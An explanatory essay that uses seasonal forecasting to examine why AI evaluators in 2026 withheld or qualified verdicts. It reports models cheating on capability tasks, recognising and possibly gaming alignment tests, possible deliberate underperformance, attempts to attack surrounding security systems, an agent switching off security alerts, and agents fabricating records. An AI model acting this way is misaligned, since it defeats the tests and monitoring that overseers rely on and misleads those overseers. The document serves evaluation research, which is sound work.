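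4. **How the withheld forecasts would have done.** If the forecaster kept them privately, the auditor can score them. Withheld forecasts that would have beaten climatology are evidence of too much abstention, and published forecasts that did worse than climatology are evidence of too little. Suppose the forecaster's tools leaned toward one category in each of 60 equal-chances areas, and that category occurred in 27 of them. Chance would produce 20. This suggests that the forecaster discarded useful information, but neighbouring areas share the same weather, so the auditor would need several seasons to be confident.

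5. **Whether abstentions are more common when the outcome is bad.** The auditor should compare the abstention rates for good and bad outcomes, as Xu did. A large difference means that the published results are not a fair sample, even if nobody intended to hide anything.

6. **The best and worst cases.** The auditor can count every missing result as favourable, then count every one as unfavourable. In the bladder cancer study, the share of cancers detected is 88% if inconclusive scans count as negative and 95% if they count as positive. A hospital that required 85% could accept the test either way, but one that required 90% would first have to decide how to treat the inconclusive scans.

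7. **The data used for scoring.** NOAA replaced its temperature verification data after the old set developed a cold bias across much of the western United States. Such a bias makes correct forecasts of warmth look wrong, and could persuade a forecaster to abstain from forecasts that were sound.

8. **The score that managers reward.** If it covers only published forecasts, the auditor should look hardest for useful results that the forecaster withheld. If it counts correct categories over the whole map, the greater risk is guesses that the forecaster has presented as forecasts.

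## AI evaluations whose results were withheld or qualified

In 2026, several organisations that test AI systems published results with a warning not to rely on them, or gave no result. In some cases a model had cheated or recognised the test. In others, the tasks were faulty or the most informative participants had dropped out. Most of the evaluators still drew some conclusion from other evidence, though the strength of that evidence varied.

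### Cheating on a capability test

METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do, summarises a model's ability as a "50% time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR expects the model to have a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

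To estimate a horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results. Leaving out some refinements, the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which *p* is one half), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

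For a capable model, the estimate depends heavily on the longest tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of its runs at one-hour tasks. On 20-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly on 30% of its runs, cheats on 30% and fails on 40%. A curve fitted to these results gives a horizon of about 9 hours if cheating counts as failure, 14 hours if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, and 39 hours if cheating counts as success. The last figure is an extrapolation, because it is nearly twice the length of the longest task.

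In June 2026, METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, more often than by any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. It published three estimates.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
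| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR treats values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, even when there is no cheating. This rules out two of the estimates and much of the interval around the other.

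Each scoring rule depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure means treating the model as if it would have failed, which is probably too pessimistic, because a model may cheat on a task it could have solved. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding those runs is sound only if the remaining ones are representative, and it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. More runs under the same conditions would not show which assumption is closest to the truth. Changing the conditions might help, since METR believes the prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats.

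METR still assessed Sol's risks. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research and development, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

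As with Chow's rule, METR only needed to know which side of the threshold the model was on. But its evidence was weaker than a working test would have provided, because the developer supplied the scores and a long-term trend can't reveal a model that departs from it. If Sol had made a large jump, the time horizon test might have shown it, but an estimated range of 11 to 270 hours is too wide to rule one out.

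METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says their review did not alter its conclusions. It acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked risk conclusions that depended on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The cheating was also evidence about how well OpenAI monitors its models. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared incidents of open misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. That inference is reasonable for behaviour a model makes little effort to hide, but much weaker for behaviour it conceals well. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks evaluators would need deep access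 to a developer's internal systems to tell whether a clean record reflected good behaviour or concealment.

METR generally publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. In May 2026 its list had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, but METR has limited capacity and skips some models, so a gap in the list doesn't mean that a measurement failed. The post on Sol was more informative than a gap because it explained the failure, but someone can quote its figures of 11.3 or 270 hours without the warning.

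### Models that recognise the test

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, withheld its verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo could not get meaningful results about its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card, which describes the model's tests and risks.

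A simple calculation shows why a good result would have been weak evidence of alignment. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned. An aligned model passes a test 98% of the time. A misaligned model also passes 98% of the time if it recognises the test, but only 40% of the time if it doesn't. If a misaligned model never recognises tests, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to 4.3%. If it recognises 90% of them, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.5%.

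Anthropic's own measure of spoken evaluation awareness, which counts how often a model mentions that it may be in a test, had improved since Claude Opus 4.5. But the system card cautions that internal and external analyses suggested the new model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. In a separate report on sabotage risk, Anthropic said it did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals or that it could deceive well enough to invalidate the company's evidence.

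METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness. It also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use. Real use is valuable evidence because it doesn't depend on fooling the model, but it isn't available in time to inform the decision to release.

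Apollo's and Anthropic's positions are compatible. Apollo declined to draw a conclusion from its own tests, while Anthropic also had alignment audits and records of heavy internal use. The remaining disagreement is about how much can be concluded from those other sources when the model may also recognise some of the audits.

Later models have made the problem harder. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo put the rate of evaluation awareness at 1% to 2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos model mentioned being in a test more often than its predecessors. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

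Counting how often models mention being tested may miss much of their awareness of it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never mentioned a test in scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour. It also examined the models' internal activity, because monitoring output will miss any awareness that a model acts on without mentioning. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that a model might also underperform on purpose in tests of dangerous capabilities.

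OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz argued that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. That argument is strongest if recognising a test makes a model behave better than usual, which it doesn't always do.

Apollo may be able to say more when it has better access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, each listing the questions the team could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain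 how any removal affects its conclusions. Mowshowitz objects that this is less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

### A test that made models look worse

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied what AI agents do when they encounter a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. They compared six models' success rates in a safety test with their success rates in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the test, whereas evaluators usually fear that models will do better in tests.

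Infobae reports that the gaps were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The test measured whether an agent respected warnings. The real situations came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Models mentioned an evaluation in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases, depending on the model.

Success seems to depend most on what the model thinks the test is for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought it was about prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in material the agent reads). The overall rate was 46.1%. A plausible explanation is that a model that suspects an attack ignores a genuine warning because it takes the warning to be part of the attack.

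These rates alone don't show that guessing a test's purpose changed an agent's behaviour, since a simpler task might both reveal its purpose and be easier to complete safely. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment, and found that telling an agent the correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. Telling it only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference.

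The experiment is good evidence that models' beliefs about the purpose of a test affect the result. It is weaker evidence that awareness of a test is harmless by itself, because the models already suspected an evaluation in more than half of the test runs, so telling them they were being tested would often have added nothing.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. When the model's reasoning treated a prompt as a test of its abilities, it was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply than when it treated the prompt as a test of its safety. Suppressing evaluation awareness as though it were one thing could therefore change a score in unexpected ways.

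In other tests, awareness of being evaluated makes models look safer. Hobbhahn reported that reducing a model's awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness made such behaviour less common. An evaluator who knows only that a model recognised a test can't tell which way the score is biased.

A fixed correction is therefore unsafe. If an evaluator added 23.8 points, the middle of the range that Hsu and Arnesen found, to every model's score on their test, the correction would be wrong by up to 13.6 points even for the models in the study. On a test where awareness improves behaviour, the same correction would increase the error.

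The gaps are also uneven enough to reverse a ranking. A model that scores 60% in the test and has a gap of 10.2 points would succeed in 70.2% of real cases, while one that scores 40% and has a gap of 37.4 points would succeed in 77.4%. However, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the company still considers the test useful for comparing models. Six models are too few to rely on this heavily, since a correlation across six has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

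The study has other limits. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, so the real warnings may have been clearer or easier to obey, which could explain part of the gap. The real cases all came from one coding tool and concerned one kind of decision. The results also can't show how a model would behave in rare situations that the records don't contain.

OpenAI kept the test but no longer treats the score as a direct estimate of behaviour in real use, and it has begun to track the gap between the two. It also tests models by having them continue real conversations while another model simulates the software tools' responses. This makes the task more realistic, but an inconsistent simulated response can still reveal to the model that it is being tested.

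The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* argues that evaluation awareness compromises the conclusions people draw from evaluations unless evaluators take steps against it. Hsu and Arnesen's results support that view for estimates of how often a model will misbehave. Their support is less clear for comparisons between models, because the test retained some information about which models behaved better.

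### Faulty tasks in coding benchmarks

An evaluation can also fail when the model behaves normally. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source software. For each problem, a model receives a description of a fault and the existing code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and removed those with defects. It became a standard measure of coding ability.

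In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other correct fixes.
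- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.
- In 5.1%, there were other faults.

The audit found faults in about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so some of the apparent slowdown in progress may have come from the faulty tests. The audit didn't examine the problems that o3 solved consistently, so the total could be higher.

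OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen problems or answers during training. This raises their scores, while faulty tests lower them. OpenAI had another model question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and for some problems each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

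The probing shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores. Removing the 82 faulty problems would not fix contamination. If one model saw more of the answers than another, the ranking could be wrong too. OpenAI was right to withdraw the benchmark as a measure of progress among the best models, because it could not estimate the size or direction of the combined bias.

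OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement because it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, but it later withdrew that recommendation as well. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

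If that estimate is right, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lenient that incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Models may also have guessed requirements that the description left out, or seen the answers in training.

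Broken tasks could explain only about 30 points of the 57-point rise in the old scores, even if every one of them had changed from a failure to a pass. The other 27 points came from tasks OpenAI had no reason to call broken, so the models did improve unless contamination explains those points. How much they improved is much less certain, partly because neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged.

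This time OpenAI didn't name a replacement. It called for new benchmarks written by experienced software developers specifically for testing models. A signal's failure is a good reason to stop using it, but it isn't evidence that the next one works. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro before auditing that benchmark's tasks in the same way, and India's forecasters had similarly replaced old monsoon predictors with new ones that had no real-time record.

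### Developers who would not work without AI

METR ran an experiment to measure how AI tools affect programmers' speed. Using data from February to June 2025, it found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025, but announced on 24 February 2026 that the new data gave an unreliable signal (METR, 2026).

The follow-up had 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. The developers described each task they planned to do on their own projects. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and the developers recorded how long it took. In the results below, a negative figure means AI saved time.

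| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up intervals include zero, so the data would be inconclusive even without other problems. METR's main concern was which developers and tasks were missing. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

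Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submit, but it can't account for the tasks they hold back. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save one hour on each of five tasks and seven hours on each of the other five, so the true saving is 40%. If the developer holds back four of the tasks with the largest savings, the measured saving will be only 20%. Adding more developers who do the same would not correct the estimate.

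After METR assigned the tasks, some developers were also less likely to finish those they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest ones, leaving them out would again make AI look less useful than it is.

METR therefore thought its estimate was probably a lower bound on the true speedup. It also believed, partly from conversations with participants, that developers were gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. This distinction is sensible because the missing tasks give a reason to expect bias in a particular direction, but estimating the size of that bias would require knowing how long those tasks would have taken.

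The direction of the error is uncertain, because developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to record the time spent on each task, which could make the measured speedup too high or too low. Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, so a change in speed may not equal a change in useful output. Developers' own estimates of their speedup can't resolve this, because METR's earlier study found such estimates quite unreliable.

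METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed to the refusals, although it thought developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause. More people might follow the rules in shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. Giving developers a fixed set of tasks would stop them from holding back the ones where AI helps most, but those tasks might be less like their ordinary work. METR also considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would make developers less selective about tasks, but it would put off even more of those who refuse to work without AI and make a real effect harder to detect.

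## When AI evaluators should withhold a verdict

AI evaluators who abstain have less to rely on than seasonal forecasters do, especially when they test alignment. A forecaster can take long-run odds from thirty years of records, and users can plan around them. Measuring the Pacific doesn't change its behavior, the forecaster can soon compare the odds with the season's outcome, and other forecasting tools may help.

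| Condition | Seasonal forecast | Test of a dangerous capability | Test of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known base rate | Yes | No, but earlier models and trends are a rough guide | Only for common misbehaviour |
| Outcomes that later check the result | Yes, within months | Partly, since a later success can refute a "not capable" verdict | Rarely for serious hidden problems |
| A signal the subject can't influence | Yes | Partly, since a model can hide an ability but can't fake a verified success | No |
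| Independent evidence | Usually | Usually | Some, but a model may recognise several tests |
| An agreed action when there is no verdict | Yes | Often, in developers' safety frameworks | Usually left to judgement |

Capability tests come closer to forecasting because evaluators can verify a success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. The model might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI made a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorised. A poor score would have been harder to interpret, because a model can underperform on purpose.

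Alignment evaluators have something like a base rate only when misbehaviour is common enough to count. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes taking past ChatGPT conversations and replacing the last reply with one from the new model. OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from Sol would break its harassment policy. When it simulated GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2, but it already knew that model's real rates, so this test is closer to a hindcast than to a forecast. OpenAI couldn't check the predictions it had published for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method. A sample of ordinary conversations also reveals little about a model that would misbehave only when given a rare opportunity.

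The model's influence on the signal is growing. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found high evaluation awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. A high score meant that the model's internal activity linked this awareness to a choice it made. However, cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. The journalist Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within months.

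An evaluator who can no longer rely on an alignment test should therefore withhold a verdict rather than give the model "equal chances of being safe". Forecasters can give a wet season a one-third chance because they drew the category boundaries to put ten of 30 past years in each. Nobody has a record of comparable AI models in which half turned out to be safe. The number would also depend on how the evaluator chose the categories. Equal chances would make a model 50% likely to be safe if the categories were "safe" and "unsafe", but 33% if the evaluator split "unsafe" into minor and serious problems.

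### What a pass and a failure can show

An evaluator who withholds an all-clear may still have good reason to issue a warning. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a serious problem, and the test wrongly flags 0.1% of sound models. Of 10,000 such models, 1,000 have the problem and 9,000 are sound.

If the test's sensitivity is 0.8, 200 faulty models pass along with 8,991 sound ones, so a model that passes has a 2.2% chance of having the problem. If the sensitivity is 0.1, 900 faulty models pass, and a pass lowers the chance only to 9.1%.

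A failure is informative on either test. The sensitive test flags 800 faulty models and nine sound ones, so a model that fails has a 98.9% chance of having the problem. The insensitive test flags 100 faulty models and the same nine sound ones, so the chance is still 91.7%.

Chow's rule turns these probabilities into decisions. Suppose the loss is 100 for wrongly clearing a faulty model, 40 for wrongly holding back a sound one, and 4 for withholding a verdict. The evaluator should give an all-clear if the chance of a problem is below 4%, give a warning if it is above 90%, and otherwise withhold a verdict. A pass justifies an all-clear only on the sensitive test, but a failure on either test justifies a warning. With these numbers, a test needs a sensitivity of about 0.63 before a pass is enough for an all-clear.

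The warning depends heavily on the low false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Chance of a problem after a failure, sensitivity 0.8 | Chance of a problem after a failure, sensitivity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.9% | 91.7% |
| 1% | 89.9% | 52.6% |
| 5% | 64.0% | 18.2% |
| 10% | 47.1% | 10.0% |

In the last row, the insensitive test flags sound and faulty models equally often, so a failure is no evidence that a model is faulty. Even the best of the 13 automatic checks that Xu studied flagged only 27% of broken programs, along with 5% of acceptable ones. If one program in ten were broken, most of the programs it flagged would be acceptable.

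Whether the rate is low also depends on the claim. If a model breaks out of a test environment and the logs confirm it, there is little doubt that it can. The breakout is weaker evidence that it would do so in ordinary use. Hsu and Arnesen's six models, for example, failed more often in the test than in real use.

The 10% starting figure is also a judgement, because there is no record to take it from. If the evidence is consistent with anything from 1% to 30%, a pass on the sensitive test leaves a chance of 0.2% to 7.9%, and a pass on the insensitive test leaves a chance of 0.9% to 28%. An evaluator who considers the whole range might withhold the all-clear even after a pass on the sensitive test. After a failure on the insensitive test, the range is 50% to 98%. At the lower end, the right response is to investigate urgently, but not yet to hold the model back.

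Repeating a weak test helps only if each run has an independent chance of finding the problem. Ten independent runs, each with a sensitivity of 0.1, would together catch 65% of faulty models, and a clean result on all ten would lower the chance of a problem to 3.8%. If a faulty model recognises the test every time, the runs after the first add no information.

### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

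METR's main disagreement with Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6 was over how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was to hidden misaligned goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* rates four general claims in Anthropic's argument. METR agreed with three: that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, that the alignment assessment had found no evidence of them, and that the model's limited abilities would make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards. It was uncertain about the fourth, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.

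The clean result is informative only if that claim holds. METR expected models to recognise Anthropic's artificial scenarios and honeypots (situations designed to tempt a model to misbehave). It considered the results "not very informative" without further study of how often models did so and how it affected their behaviour.

METR also knew of low-severity misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed, which is direct evidence that its sensitivity was below 1, though a test that misses small problems might still catch serious ones. The weakness affected three of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic had considered, because the argument for low risk in each relied partly on the assessment. The three routes were holding back effort on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models and sabotaging decisions in major governments.

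The review made a similar complaint about capabilities. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher was a survey of 16 employees. Five initially answered that it could or probably could, and all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, and it recommended tests that could set a firmer upper limit on the model's capabilities.

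METR still accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion, partly because of the model's record in public use. That was reasonable, because a conclusion can have enough support even when some arguments for it are weak.

### A procedure for deciding

An evaluator can reduce the room for argument by settling most of the decision before testing begins:

1. Name the claim and the decision that depends on it.
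2. Fix in advance what would make a run uninformative.
3. Measure the test's sensitivity with planted problems.
4. Record "no problem found" separately from "uninformative".
5. Look for evidence that doesn't share the test's weakness.
6. State what will happen if there is no verdict.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which a user told an AI agent not to send messages on Slack, and the agent turned off security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them. An evaluator might want to know whether a new coding agent would do something similar.

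"The agent is safe" is too broad a claim to test. In *The Illusion of Evaluation*, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) propose a record that links one version of a product to one limited claim and one decision. For an AI agent, the claim might be that this version, with these permissions, does not disable security monitoring without authorisation, and the decision might be whether to let it work unattended on a company's servers. Palia and colleagues point out that different decisions need different evidence. One verified failure can justify fixing the agent, but it doesn't show how often the failure would occur.

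The second step prevents the evaluator from counting a test that could not have found a problem. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) develops this idea for social media platforms. When a platform reverses a removal after a user appeals, it concedes that the removal was wrong. A platform might claim an error rate of at most 3% but reverse 47,000 of a million removals. Its records contradict the claim if more than about 64% of those reversals are genuine admissions of error. A low number of reversals wouldn't confirm the claim, because many users never appeal. If users could appeal only 2% of removals, reversals could never exceed the 3% limit.

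Agarwal and colleagues therefore want platforms to define in advance the cases in which the check could never reveal a breach, and to report those cases as uninformative. Their paper is theoretical and has no results from a real platform, but the same logic applies to the coding agent. If the agent has no permission to change the alert settings, it can't fail the test, so its clean record is uninformative.

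A run can also be uninformative because the evaluator scores it too early, before a change the agent requested has taken effect. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, replayed fixed sequences of actions with delays of up to a quarter of a second. In all 150 trials with a delay, the score at the end of the run differed from the score after the change took effect. When runs shared the same service, a delayed change from one run also altered the next. The researchers built in the delays, so the results show that the problem can occur but not how common it is. They recommend reporting a run as unresolved until nothing still in progress could change its outcome. For the coding agent, the evaluator would have to check that the alerts were still on after every pending command had finished.

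### Planting problems to measure sensitivity

To measure sensitivity, the evaluator can plant problems and count how many the test finds. For example, it could include versions of the agent trained or instructed to disable alerts in certain circumstances. If the test catches all of seven such agents, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its sensitivity to that kind of agent is above 0.63, the level needed in the earlier example. If the test misses one, it would have to catch ten of 11 to give the same confidence.

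A test's name can be misleading. Xu examined a detector for blank screens in programs built by an AI agent. Human reviewers had labelled 90 programs as blank, and the detector caught none of them, so its sensitivity was probably below 3.3%. Changing its threshold would not have fixed it, because it approximated overall brightness, which barely distinguished blank screens from good ones.

Planting known problems in a test is a way to check the AI judge as well as the scenario. Business Standard reports Anthropic's concern that an AI judge can pass a harmful answer just because it includes a caution. If agents planted in the test disable alerts and the judge still passes them, the test needs a better judge.

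The main weakness of this method is that planted problems may be easier to find than real ones. A model instructed to misbehave may do so openly, while a model with hidden goals might behave well whenever its inputs look like a test. The evaluator should therefore include planted agents that try to avoid detection. If it can't, it should treat the measured sensitivity as an upper estimate.

A test's sensitivity can also change between models. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built honeypots to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Sol's result shows that the honeypots can detect this behaviour in at least one model, but they may be less sensitive for Astra if it is better at recognising them. OpenAI has acknowledged,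 Infobae reports, that a later generation of models may recognise an environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to an earlier one. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the planted-problem check for each generation.

### Keeping a record with more than pass and fail

Xu's three-valued record separates skipped checks from passed ones. Agent tests need a further distinction, because an agent can complete a run without encountering the danger.

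*AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safe runs from inconclusive ones in a test of 20 combinations of AI models and agent software. Each combination was run on 328 cases, with malicious content placed in locations such as files, web pages and stored memories. A run counted as unsafe if any predefined warning sign appeared. If none appeared, it counted as safe when the records were good enough to judge, and as inconclusive when missing records or technical faults prevented a reliable judgement. Failing to complete the task did not by itself make a run inconclusive. The paper also separates safe runs in which the agent definitely encountered the malicious content from those in which this was not confirmed.

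Agents behaved unsafely in 68% of the 6,560 runs, but still completed the task in nearly all of those. An evaluator who looked only at the finished work, without judging safety separately, would have recorded those runs as successes.

Suppose the coding agent has 100 test runs. In 60 it has a reason to disable the alerts but leaves them on, in 30 it has no such reason, and in 10 the logs are missing. If the evaluator counts all 100 as passes, the agent's failure rate appears to be below 3.0% with 95% confidence. Counting only the 60 informative runs raises that limit to 4.9%. If the test detects only half of the problems planted to check it, the limit rises to nearly 10%. These figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use.

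An evaluator should also record the evidence for a failing verdict. In the system that Xu studied, an AI judge listed no reason for 32.5% of the programs it rejected, so nobody could check from those records whether the rejections were justified.

Good records also let an evaluator withdraw a verdict later. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* discusses evaluations in which supposedly isolated models reached real systems because of a faulty set-up. Anthropic found three such cases after reviewing more than 141,000 runs. The article argues that buyers should be able to find out whether an evaluator ran their tests in a configuration that later proved faulty. The evaluator has to save the model version and configuration for each run to make this possible.

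If too few informative runs remain, the evaluator needs other evidence. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports OpenAI's view that fixed tests, monitoring of real use, and audits by AI agents that search for failures are more convincing together than any one alone. The agents' audits have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. These audits can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, and finding nothing may only mean that the search was too weak. Records of real use are especially useful for the coding agent, because it has less reason to suspect a test when it is doing real work.

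### Acting without a verdict

Companies still have to decide how to handle a model when evaluators withhold a verdict. Anthropic and OpenAI have often responded to a missing verdict on dangerous capabilities by applying the safeguards that a dangerous model would need.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, though it had not determined whether the model needed them. Under its policy at the time, a model needed stronger protections if it had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one. The ASL-3 protections included classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model was below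 the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision that July, treating ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and flagging potentially unsafe ones for expert review. OpenAI then classified gpt-5-thinking the same way. In *Risky Business*, NTI, which works on biological and nuclear threats, praised the ChatGPT agent decision as an example for other developers.

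The choice was harder with Astra because the threshold was higher and OpenAI was still developing the model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, monitored all uses of the model as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level.

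The precaution turned out to be justified in that case, but one case can't show how often it would be unnecessary. The better argument for it is that applying safeguards to a harmless model means some users face needless refusals, while omitting them from a dangerous one may cause harm that the company can't undo.

Apollo gave no verdict on the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model based on its own assessment and other evidence. This can be reasonable if the remaining evidence can reveal the same problem and doesn't fail for the same reason. METR's review shows that it was in doubt whether the evidence could reveal the problem. The evidence might also have failed for the same reason, since Opus 4.6 might have recognised that it was being tested by both Apollo and Anthropic.

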